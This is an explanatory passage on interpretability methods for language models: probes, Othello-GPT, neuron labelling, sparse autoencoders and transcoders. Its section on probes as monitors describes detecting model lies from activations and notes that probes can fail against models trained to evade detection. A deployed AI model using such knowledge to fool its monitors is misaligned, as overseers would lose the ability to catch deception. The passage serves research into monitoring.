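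Deleting only the first probe's direction, as many researchers do, can leave the property detectable by a new probe, as *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows. If a model stores a property $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, deleting the first coordinate disables a probe that reads it, but a new probe can read the second. In small models trained on tasks such as tracking bracket depth, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs.

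The number of directions deleted made a large difference in a version of Pythia-160M fine-tuned to track whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Deleting one direction lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points on average, which suggested that the model hardly used the property. Deleting 256 directions removed 71% of the model's accuracy above chance, compared with 2.4% for 256 random directions. Even then, new probes could often recover some of the property. All of these methods remove only what a linear probe can read, so a model might still use the same information in a nonlinear form.

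### Why the best layer for a probe isn't where the work happens

When probe accuracy is plotted by layer, it often rises and then levels off. The rise marks the first layer at which this kind of probe can detect the property in the probed token's row of the residual stream. The model may have computed the property earlier in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or in another token's row, from which an attention head later copied it. Accuracy stays high after the rise because the residual stream carries information forward, whether or not later layers use it.

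The layer where a probe is most accurate can differ from the layer where removing the probed information does the most damage. When Elazar and colleagues had BERT predict masked words, probes for part of speech did best in the last layers, but removing that information did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12. In a version of Pythia-160M fine-tuned to track bracket depth, Jiang found that probe accuracy peaked at 98.8% in the last layer, while deleting the probe's direction did the most damage four layers earlier, with an average loss of 30.2 points. The layer with the most damage doesn't show where the model computes bracket depth either, because, as Jiang argues, deleting one direction measures only how much the model depends on one copy of the information.

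Later layers can also restore information that a researcher removes from an earlier one. Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, leaving the input words unmasked, and trained new probes on later layers. Those probes lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known probing result comes from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which trained a GPT-style model with 8 layers and 512 columns on 20 million games of Othello instead of text. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The model, Othello-GPT, received only lists of random legal moves, such as "E3", with no information about the rules or the board, and learned to predict the next move.

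Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a version trained without the quarter of all possible games that open with C5 still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with an error rate of 20.4% at the best layer, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%, but only to about 25% on the untrained network. The activations therefore encoded the board, apparently in a nonlinear form.

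To test whether the model used it, they changed the activations $x$ by gradient descent until the probe reported a board $B'$ with one disc altered:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial\, \text{loss}(\text{probe}(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

They repeated the edit at successive layers, since later layers would otherwise restore the old board. They then compared the model's top $N$ predictions with the $N$ legal moves on the new board and counted the wrong and missing moves. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. They worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is much stronger evidence than probe accuracy, because the predictions changed as the rules of Othello require.

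*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that Othello-GPT represents the board linearly. The model represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect whether a disc was black or white. "Mine" means black on one move and white on the next, so a direction for "mine" can't separate black from white over a whole game. Linear probes trained to detect "mine" and "yours" reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for black and white.

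Editing also became simpler. Adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction at every layer left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as with gradient descent. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and left an average of 0.02 errors. A linear probe can therefore fail because of the labels the researcher chose rather than because of anything about the model.

### How general the board model is

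*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the model first works out the board and then uses it to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues had already found this account incomplete, because from about the middle of the game the correct moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the full board. Edits to the model's representation of the board still worked late in the game, so the model seems to combine the board with simpler methods. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal moves, and the model may not need the whole board to find them.

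In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether transformers trained on Othello rely on the board when learning something new. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned models on a few examples, and checked whether move sequences leading to the same board received the same prediction. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer pretrained on Othello scored 0.703, and one without that pretraining scored 0.708. The pretrained model was also worse at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.624 against 0.843. It tended to treat boards alike if they allowed the same next moves.

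This doesn't contradict the editing experiments, because a model can use the board to choose moves without organising new learning around it. But the result counts against the idea that Othello-GPT has a general-purpose model of the game. However, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, and found that they learned very similar board features. This makes it less likely that the representation is an accident of one model, though similar features aren't evidence of how the models use them.

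Chess gives more reason for doubt. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models with the same number of layers and columns as GPT-2 small. They played legal moves against each model to provoke an illegal reply. Against a model trained on 10 million random games, they succeeded in 97.2% of games when they chose the moves most likely to cause an illegal reply, and in 67.3% when they chose moves at random.

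Balogh and Jelasity also tried choosing the moves that most confused a probe for the board. If the model relied on the information the probe detects, this should have worked better than random play, but it succeeded in only 54.1% of games. They conclude that the probed boards play no causal role in most of their models. However, their probes use the last layer, where the model's move is already mostly determined. The Othello edits also changed earlier layers, which may explain some of the difference.

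### Probes as monitors

A monitor checks a model's activations while it runs and raises an alarm if they suggest, for example, that the model is lying. Linear probes suit this job because they add very little computation. The model has already computed the activations, and on GPT-2 small a probe adds only 768 multiplications per token. A monitor can also use directions from a sparse autoencoder, but a probe can be trained specifically to detect the property of interest.

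A monitor can detect lying from any signal that reliably accompanies it, even if the signal plays no part in producing the lie. Explaining the lie requires more, because a researcher has to find the activations that cause it and work out how later layers use them. Elazar and colleagues' phrase probe would detect phrases fairly well, even though BERT's last layer doesn't need the information.

A signal that merely accompanies the property may disappear when the inputs change. In the two-coordinate example, the probe along (1, −1) is perfect as long as the same noise $n$ appears in both coordinates. If a new kind of text has independent noise $n_1$ and $n_2$ in the two coordinates, the probe's reading becomes $y + n_1 - n_2$, which is noisier than the reading from the simple difference of means. Test examples from the same source as the training data would not reveal this problem.

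Naseem reports that probes for false statements reach reasonable accuracy but have trouble with sophisticated deception and with models trained to evade detection. A probe is especially vulnerable to such training if the model doesn't use the probe's direction, because the model can then change that direction without changing its behaviour.

A probe needs to be even more accurate when the property it detects is rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of lies, raises a false alarm on 1% of honest answers, and monitors a million answers of which 100 are lies. It would catch 95 lies and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be real. The probe could still be useful for selecting answers for a slower, more careful check.

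## Studying single neurons and attention heads

To train a probe, researchers choose a property and look for it in the activations. They can also start with one component of GPT-2 and try to find out what it does. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons and 144 attention heads. Rotating the residual stream changes all of its columns but leaves every neuron and head unchanged, so neurons and heads are more natural to label than columns.

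### What excites a neuron and what it writes

A GPT-2 neuron computes one number $a$ from the normalised row $x$, then adds that multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream:

$$a = \text{GELU}(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x + b), \qquad \text{output} = a\,w_{\text{out}}.$$

Researchers usually start by running the model on a large body of text and reading the ten or twenty passages where the neuron's activation $a$ is highest. These passages are called top-activating examples. If they all come from medical abstracts, for example, researchers provisionally label the neuron "medical text".

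Top-activating examples cover very little of what a neuron does. Suppose a neuron reaches 8 on one token in a thousand and 0.7 on one token in five. Averaged over all tokens, the strong activations come to 0.008 and the weak ones to 0.14, so the weak ones contribute about 17 times as much to the neuron's total output, yet none of them would appear among the top examples. Researchers therefore also sample passages with weaker activations. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) describes a neuron in a recent language model that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the label "Titanic" fits only its strongest activations.

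The output vector $w_{\text{out}}$ gives separate evidence. Multiplying it by the unembedding gives a score for every vocabulary token, which shows which tokens the neuron directly promotes or suppresses. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron that makes whole numbers between 1700 and 2050 less likely, apparently suppressing years. This method works best in late layers, because an early neuron acts mainly through later blocks and its direct effect on the logits may be a small part of what it does.

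### How the choice of texts can mislead

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most activated a unit they called neuron 221. Among Quora questions, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Any one of these sets alone would have supported a confident label for the neuron.

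The team then showed annotators sets of ten sentences without saying which were top-activating and which were random. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80%), but also for 27 of 33 random directions (82%). They found one in only 4 of 29 random sets (14%). Across four datasets, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average.

BERT's geometry explains much of this. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences in a dataset that lie furthest in any direction tend to be near each other and have something in common. Each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space, so what these sentences have in common probably differs from one dataset to another.

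Some patterns held more widely. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily along a unit's activation range. It did for 27% of word-unit pairs in the novels and 23% in the Wikipedia passages, but only 7% in both.

The "neurons" in that study were coordinates of BERT's last-layer output, which correspond to coordinates of GPT-2's residual stream. Given the rotation argument, it isn't very surprising that they did no better than random directions. MLP neurons might do better, but a researcher who labels one should still test it on several kinds of text and compare the results with those for random directions.

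*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which promote one particular next token are less prone to the illusion, because their function should be the same in any context. Its top-activating prompts for each neuron also came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

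### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL

Reading examples by hand is too slow for a whole model. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, GPT-4 received pieces of text with the neuron's activation on every token and wrote a short explanation. In a separate step, GPT-4 used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text. The explanation's score measured how well the predicted activations correlated with the real ones.

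Take a neuron that responds to "Canada" and "Ottawa", with the explanation "mentions of Canada by name".

| Token | from | Canada | to | Ottawa | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Predicted from the explanation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.75 even though the explanation misses half of what the neuron responds to. A score of 0.8 is therefore good, but an explanation with that score can still be substantially wrong.

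According to OpenAI's announcement of the same name, the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and just over 1,000 neurons (about 0.3%) had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, but the team found some unusual ones, including neurons for similes and one for breaks in a pattern. Cammarata, who started the project, later wrote that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

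Low scores could mean that the neurons had no short description or that GPT-4 failed to find it. Some evidence supports the second possibility, since human explanations scored better than GPT-4's, stronger explainer models scored better than weaker ones, and revising an explanation after looking for counterexamples raised its score. But scores also depended on the model under study. They were worse for larger models and improved when the team trained models with different activation functions.

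Even a high-scoring explanation describes only which inputs activate a neuron, not how the model uses the activation. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which the model might use to capitalise the next word or to count sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations more strictly. One test checked whether a neuron activated on all the texts that mention the concept in its explanation and on no others. The other changed the neuron's activation to see whether this affected how the model used the concept. Even for the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident, error rates were high and changing the neurons' activations had little or no effect.

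### Neurons that recur across training runs

Another way to find neurons worth explaining is to train the same model several times and see which neurons reappear. Gurnee and colleagues used five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, which another group had trained from different random seeds. The neurons in these replications aren't those of OpenAI's released models. Gurnee and colleagues correlated the activations of every neuron in one copy with those of every neuron in the other four, using 100 million tokens from the Pile.

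With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match will look fairly good even if there is nothing special about it. They therefore computed a baseline by replacing each layer's neurons with random mixtures of them. A neuron's excess correlation is

$$\varrho_i = \underset{m}{\text{mean}}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\Big),$$

where $\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of copy $m$ and $\bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation with random mixture $j$. If individual neurons were an arbitrary choice of unit, the mixtures would match equally well and $\varrho_i$ would be about 0.

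Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) and 4.16% of those in GPT-2 small met it. A neuron with a good match in one copy of the model usually had a good match in all of them.

Universal neurons were mostly inactive, with occasional very high values, as expected of a neuron that detects one specific thing. The input sums of other neurons roughly followed a bell curve. Most universal neurons had clear interpretations. Some responded to a particular letter and to words that begin with it, one responded when the previous token contained a comma, and others tracked position in the text. In the late layers, many promoted or suppressed a set of related tokens, such as second-person pronouns, and the suppressing neurons usually came after the promoting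 ones.

A follow-up paper, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), compared five GPT-2 small models after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps. Universal neurons mostly stayed universal, especially in deeper layers, and ablating them significantly affected predictions.

Neurons without a close match may still be meaningful, despite the low percentages. Two copies of GPT-2 could divide the same subject differently. For example, the first could have one neuron for European cities, while the second has separate neurons for capitals and ports. None of these three neurons would have a close match, but all of them would be easy to label.

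### What attention maps can show

An attention map is a grid of one head's attention weights, with a row for each token receiving information and a column for each token that information can come from. GPT-2 small produces 144 of these maps for the Mary and John prompt. If a head's last row has 0.9 in the column for "Mary", most of its attention from the last token goes to that name, but this doesn't establish that the head uses the name to make the prediction.

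A token's contribution to a head's output depends on both its attention weight and its value vector, which the head's output matrix expands to 768 numbers. The contribution is the weight times the expanded vector. For example, if a head gives "When" a weight of 0.9 and "Mary" a weight of 0.1, but their expanded vectors have lengths 0.5 and 20, their contributions have lengths 0.45 and 2. The attention map would suggest that "Mary" has little influence on the head's output, although it contributes the most. Even a large contribution may have no effect on the prediction if it points in a direction that no later block uses.

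The clearest case of attention that carries little information is attention to the first token in GPT-2 small, which serves as an attention sink. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that, when active, make a later head attend more to this token, which shrinks the head's output and in effect switches the head off. For example, if a head gives the first token 20% of its attention and a neuron raises that token's score by 3, its share rises to 83%, leaving 17% for all the other tokens. An attention map that shows a head attending mostly to the first token, such as "When", may therefore come from a head that is effectively off on that prompt.

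Columns in an attention map also stand for positions, and the vector at a position soon contains information about more than its own word. In the "Mr Dursley" example, the later head attends to "urs" because of what an earlier head stored there. The map shows which position the head attended to, but not which of the information stored there caused it to attend or what it copied.

Barez and colleagues recount that visualising attention in transformers led to a dispute in 2019 over whether attention can explain a model's behaviour. Attention maps are still useful for suggesting what a head might do, and researchers have worked out the roles of some GPT-2 heads by combining maps with experiments. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* ablated heads that it had paired with next-token neurons, and the probability of the neuron's token fell more on prompts where the head had been active.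 Ablation gives better evidence than a map because it measures the head's effect on the output.

### The case against neurons

If superposition makes most neurons polysemantic, a label for a single neuron will usually be incomplete or wrong. Many researchers therefore concluded that neurons were the wrong unit of analysis and turned to sparse autoencoders, which learn a larger set of directions in activation space to use instead.

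Early measurements seemed to support them. Besides the poor scores for GPT-2 XL, Cammarata cites a 2023 Anthropic study of a small one-layer language model, in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in the image model AlexNet were less complete and harder to understand than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

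Most neurons would be hard to label if superposition were common, but also if the tools of 2023 were poor. Cammarata, who helped find some of the original evidence for superposition and is now at the AI company Goodfire, defended the view that the tools were poor in October 2026.

That evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the news site Newsroom America (2026), Cammarata now attributes this to a V shape in both. A second example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron does.

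Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also mostly easy to interpret. The smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as one for all cars, whereas superposition would have predicted more neurons that respond to mixtures of unrelated things. This is fairly strong evidence about InceptionV1, but it is an image classifier, and the findings may not hold for language models.

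The essay's main figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata says these numbers depend on how far into the weak activations one looks and on what counts as one thing.

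The second choice is the greater concern, because people who look hard enough can find something in common between almost any two contexts. Cammarata explains most apparent mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns during training to detect new patterns related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Observing these steps during training is good evidence that the patterns a neuron detects are connected. Where nobody has traced the steps, a fair control would be to measure how often judges find a connection between contexts taken from two different neurons.

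Newsroom America also reports two objections. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals and said the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

### Goodfire's tests on Qwen

The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. This kind of model divides each MLP into many small "experts" and uses a router to choose a few of them for each token. AI agents experimented on the model's neurons and wrote descriptions of them.

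| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero | Loss rises by 2.9% |
| Use a description to tell text that activates the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Replace a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description | Recovers 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating it |
| Use a description to write text that activates the neuron | Activations higher than any in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

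Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's activations by which components caused them and which used them. They found that most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the others, but they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

The simulation result is the most informative of these because it measures whether a description captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks, since random text is easy to rule out. Distinguishing a passage about the Titanic from one about another shipwreck would be a harder test. The study's analysis of roles includes random-direction baselines, which address the problem Bolukbasi and colleagues raised.

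Qwen's neurons also differ from GPT-2's. They are gated, as Llama 3's are, using a design called SwiGLU:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}}\cdot x).$$

SiLU is a smooth function much like GELU. If the gate's dot product is 4 and the other is −2, the activation is about −7.9. If they are −4 and −2, the gate is almost closed and the activation is only 0.14. A gated neuron can therefore be strongly active in either direction and can require two conditions at once. A GPT-2 neuron has one input pattern, and its activation never falls below about −0.17, so it can be strongly active only in the positive direction. The Qwen percentages can't be assumed to hold for GPT-2, especially since Bills and colleagues found that the activation function affects how well explanations score.

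### How many neurons a model needs

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first of Goodfire's tests on 23 open models. For each, it found how many neurons the model must keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary, non-expert models.

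The reply also points out that Goodfire didn't touch the one expert that processes every token. With that expert's neurons included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, compared with the 7.8% that Goodfire's figure implies. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%. These results weaken the claim that neurons are sparse, but they don't test whether the neurons are legible.

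Even when a model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, most may be irrelevant to a given behaviour, so an explanation of that behaviour can leave them out. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as those made of sparse autoencoder features.

In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire's results rest on and proposes tests on gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training), and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. An explanation would be most useful for unusual inputs, but a description based on ordinary text might fail on them.

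### Judging neurons by what they write

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, offer a different defence of neurons. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic judging by its inputs, but in both cases it adds the token "John", which an automated description of its inputs didn't mention.

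They used the Jacobian lens to decode what neurons write, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. This criterion is more lenient than Goodfire's. A lens that returns single tokens can't distinguish between different people named John, and a neuron that writes the same name for unrelated reasons still needs a separate explanation for each one.

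In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap also selected neurons to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Even if every neuron had exactly one function, superposition could still occur in GPT-2 small's crowded residual stream, because a later block receives only the sum of what the neurons write. Single-function neurons would make it easier to identify what wrote to a row of the stream, but a researcher would still have to work out which parts of the sum the later block uses.

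Only 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons were rated interpretable in 2023, compared with roughly 90% of those in Qwen3-32B more recently. The gap has at least three possible causes: better tools, a different kind of neuron, and a looser standard for deciding that a neuron has a single function. Running the 2026 tools on GPT-2 XL and scoring their descriptions by the 2023 method would help separate these causes.

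## Decomposing activations into sparse features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, much simpler network that splits the sum in GPT-2 small's residual stream into parts. It approximates each row of 768 numbers as a weighted sum of a few directions, chosen from tens of thousands it has learned. An SAE is trained without labels, so unlike a probe, it can find properties that no one thought to look for.

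### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns an activation $x$ into $n$ non-negative numbers, and a decoder, which turns those numbers back into an approximation $\hat x$. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

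ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Researchers call each entry of $z$ a latent. Each latent's direction is the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, usually scaled to length 1. An SAE with 32,768 latents for GPT-2 small has about 50 million weights, 40% as many as GPT-2 small.

Training adjusts these weights to minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1.$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second term, the L1 penalty, is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' values, and it pushes most latents to zero.

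In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, an SAE can recover a single active feature exactly. Let $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ be unit vectors 120 degrees apart, and let an SAE with three latents and no biases use them as both its encoder and decoder directions. For the activation $2d_1$, the encoder computes 2, −1 and −1. ReLU turns these into (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns $2d_1$.

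For the activation $2d_1 + d_2$, the readings are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the SAE returns $1.5d_1$. This output omits the second feature, and its squared error is a quarter of the activation's squared length. The code (2, 1, 0) would reconstruct the activation exactly, but a single pass through the encoder doesn't produce it.

The L1 penalty also makes active latents too small. For the activation $2d_1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the loss $(2-z)^2 + 0.4z$ is lowest at $z = 1.8$ rather than 2. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a TopK SAE, which drops the penalty, keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero. At the same number of active latents, it reconstructed activations better than the standard SAE, and the gap grew as the autoencoders got larger. The disadvantage is that every token gets the same number of active latents, whether it is a comma or a rare surname.

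Researchers label latents as they label neurons, from the top-activating passages and the tokens each one promotes, and they can make the same mistakes. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" scores well under OpenAI's 2023 method, although the latent is inactive on most other uses of the word. This problem is worse for more specific latents.

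### Reconstruction error

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 small's residual stream at layer 8 and on GPT-4 activations. Before training, they scaled each activation vector to length 1, which should keep the massive activations at the first position from dominating the loss.

The error fell steadily as they added latents, but towards a floor above zero. For GPT-4, they fitted the share of variance left unexplained as

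$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50+0.26\ln k-0.017\ln n-0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32-0.085\ln k}.$$

Doubling the number of latents reduces the first term by only about 11%. With 32 active latents, the second term is 0.20 for any $n$, so if the formula holds, an SAE with unlimited latents would still miss a fifth of the variance. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure or unstructured noise, which a sparse sum captures poorly.

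"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" tested whether the part of the residual stream that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reconstruct matters to the model. It replaced the residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction and let the model finish its computation. With the largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares this increase in loss with the increase from setting the residual stream to zero. Setting it to zero raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

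The latents seem closer to the model's own units than the columns of the residual stream are. When Gao and colleagues removed single latents at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the effects were concentrated on the equivalent of 10% to 14% of the logits at that position and later ones. When they removed single columns, the figure was 60%, about what one would expect from a random change.

### Days of the week in a circle

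An SAE describes an activation as a sum of separate directions, but some concepts might need a plane. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024) argued that an SAE would represent such a plane with many latents, each responding to one part of it, because using two latents that are always active together would incur a larger sparsity penalty. The latents for one plane should then point in similar directions.

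"Not All Language Model Features Are Linear" (Engels et al., 2024) grouped the latents of existing GPT-2 small sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. At layer 7, the plot for one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle. Two other groups showed the same pattern for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Labeling separate latents "Monday" and "Tuesday" would not have revealed this arrangement.

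Engels and colleagues also scored 1,000 groups on how poorly each could be split into independent parts or parts that are never active together. The three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. The team doesn't know why it found so few other interpretable examples.

There is no evidence that GPT-2 small calculates with its circles. It correctly answered 8 of 49 questions such as what day is two days from Monday, and 10 of 144 equivalent questions about months. Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers. Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. In the early layers of those two models, changing only a day's position on the circle altered the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

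Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday on the circle of weekdays in Mistral 7B, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Adding a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Pushing a day halfway to its neighbour changed the hour the model predicted by about a minute, while an equal push in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

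Equal steps around the circle at layer 2 also had little effect near a weekday and a large effect between weekdays. The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 XL, though mainly for movements along the circle. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. If so, an SAE with one latent per day captures the states and misses only their arrangement. But weekdays are themselves discrete, so the result may not extend to continuous properties such as colour.

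### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE trained on an MLP block's output describes what the block wrote, but not how the block computed it. A transcoder is a wide, sparse network trained to imitate the block. It receives the MLP's input $x$ and predicts its output:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}},$$

$$\text{loss} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x)-\text{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1.$$

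Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, showed why this is useful for tracing computations. If feature $i$ in one layer writes along $d_i$, and feature $j$ in a later layer reads along $e_j$, the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is

$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j).$$

Only $z_i$ depends on the prompt. If the fixed dot product is 0.5 and $z_i$ is 4, feature $i$ contributes 2. By contrast, when an ordinary MLP sits between two SAE features, the strength of their connection changes from prompt to prompt. Researchers chain contributions like that of feature $i$ into attribution graphs to trace whole behaviours.

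Transcoder features don't seem to be worse than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues read the top-activating examples for 50 features of each kind from Pythia-410M, without knowing which kind each was, and judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. In GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, transcoders preserved the models' predictions at least as well as SAEs of equal sparsity, though the team had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders.

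"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" also tried to work out what GPT-2 small's transcoder features do without reading any text that activates them. Feature 355 in layer 8 received input from features for semicolons, surnames, years such as 1973 and an opening bracket. The researchers guessed from these inputs that it responds to semicolons in citations, and the texts that activated it most strongly included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". This is better evidence than a label written after reading the examples, because the examples could have contradicted the guess.

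A further test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a later year. The test kept only a few transcoder features or neurons in one MLP block and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, features preserved the behaviour better than neurons did. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance because it raised the logits of all years about equally. A few features recovered most of the behaviour, but even the full transcoder performed worse than the original model.

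A crosscoder addresses a different problem. The residual stream carries features forward, so separate SAEs for GPT-2 small's 12 layers may list the same feature many times. A crosscoder, a design that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, uses one set of latents for several layers:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}x^{\ell}+b\Big), \qquad \hat x^{\ell} = W^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}z+b^{\ell}.$$

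Each latent in a crosscoder has a separate decoder vector for every layer. If those vectors are long in layers 4 to 9 and close to zero elsewhere, the feature probably appears at layer 4 and fades after layer 9. Researchers also train crosscoders on two models at once, such as a model before and after fine-tuning, to look for features that only one of them has.

### Countries and continents in GPT-2 small

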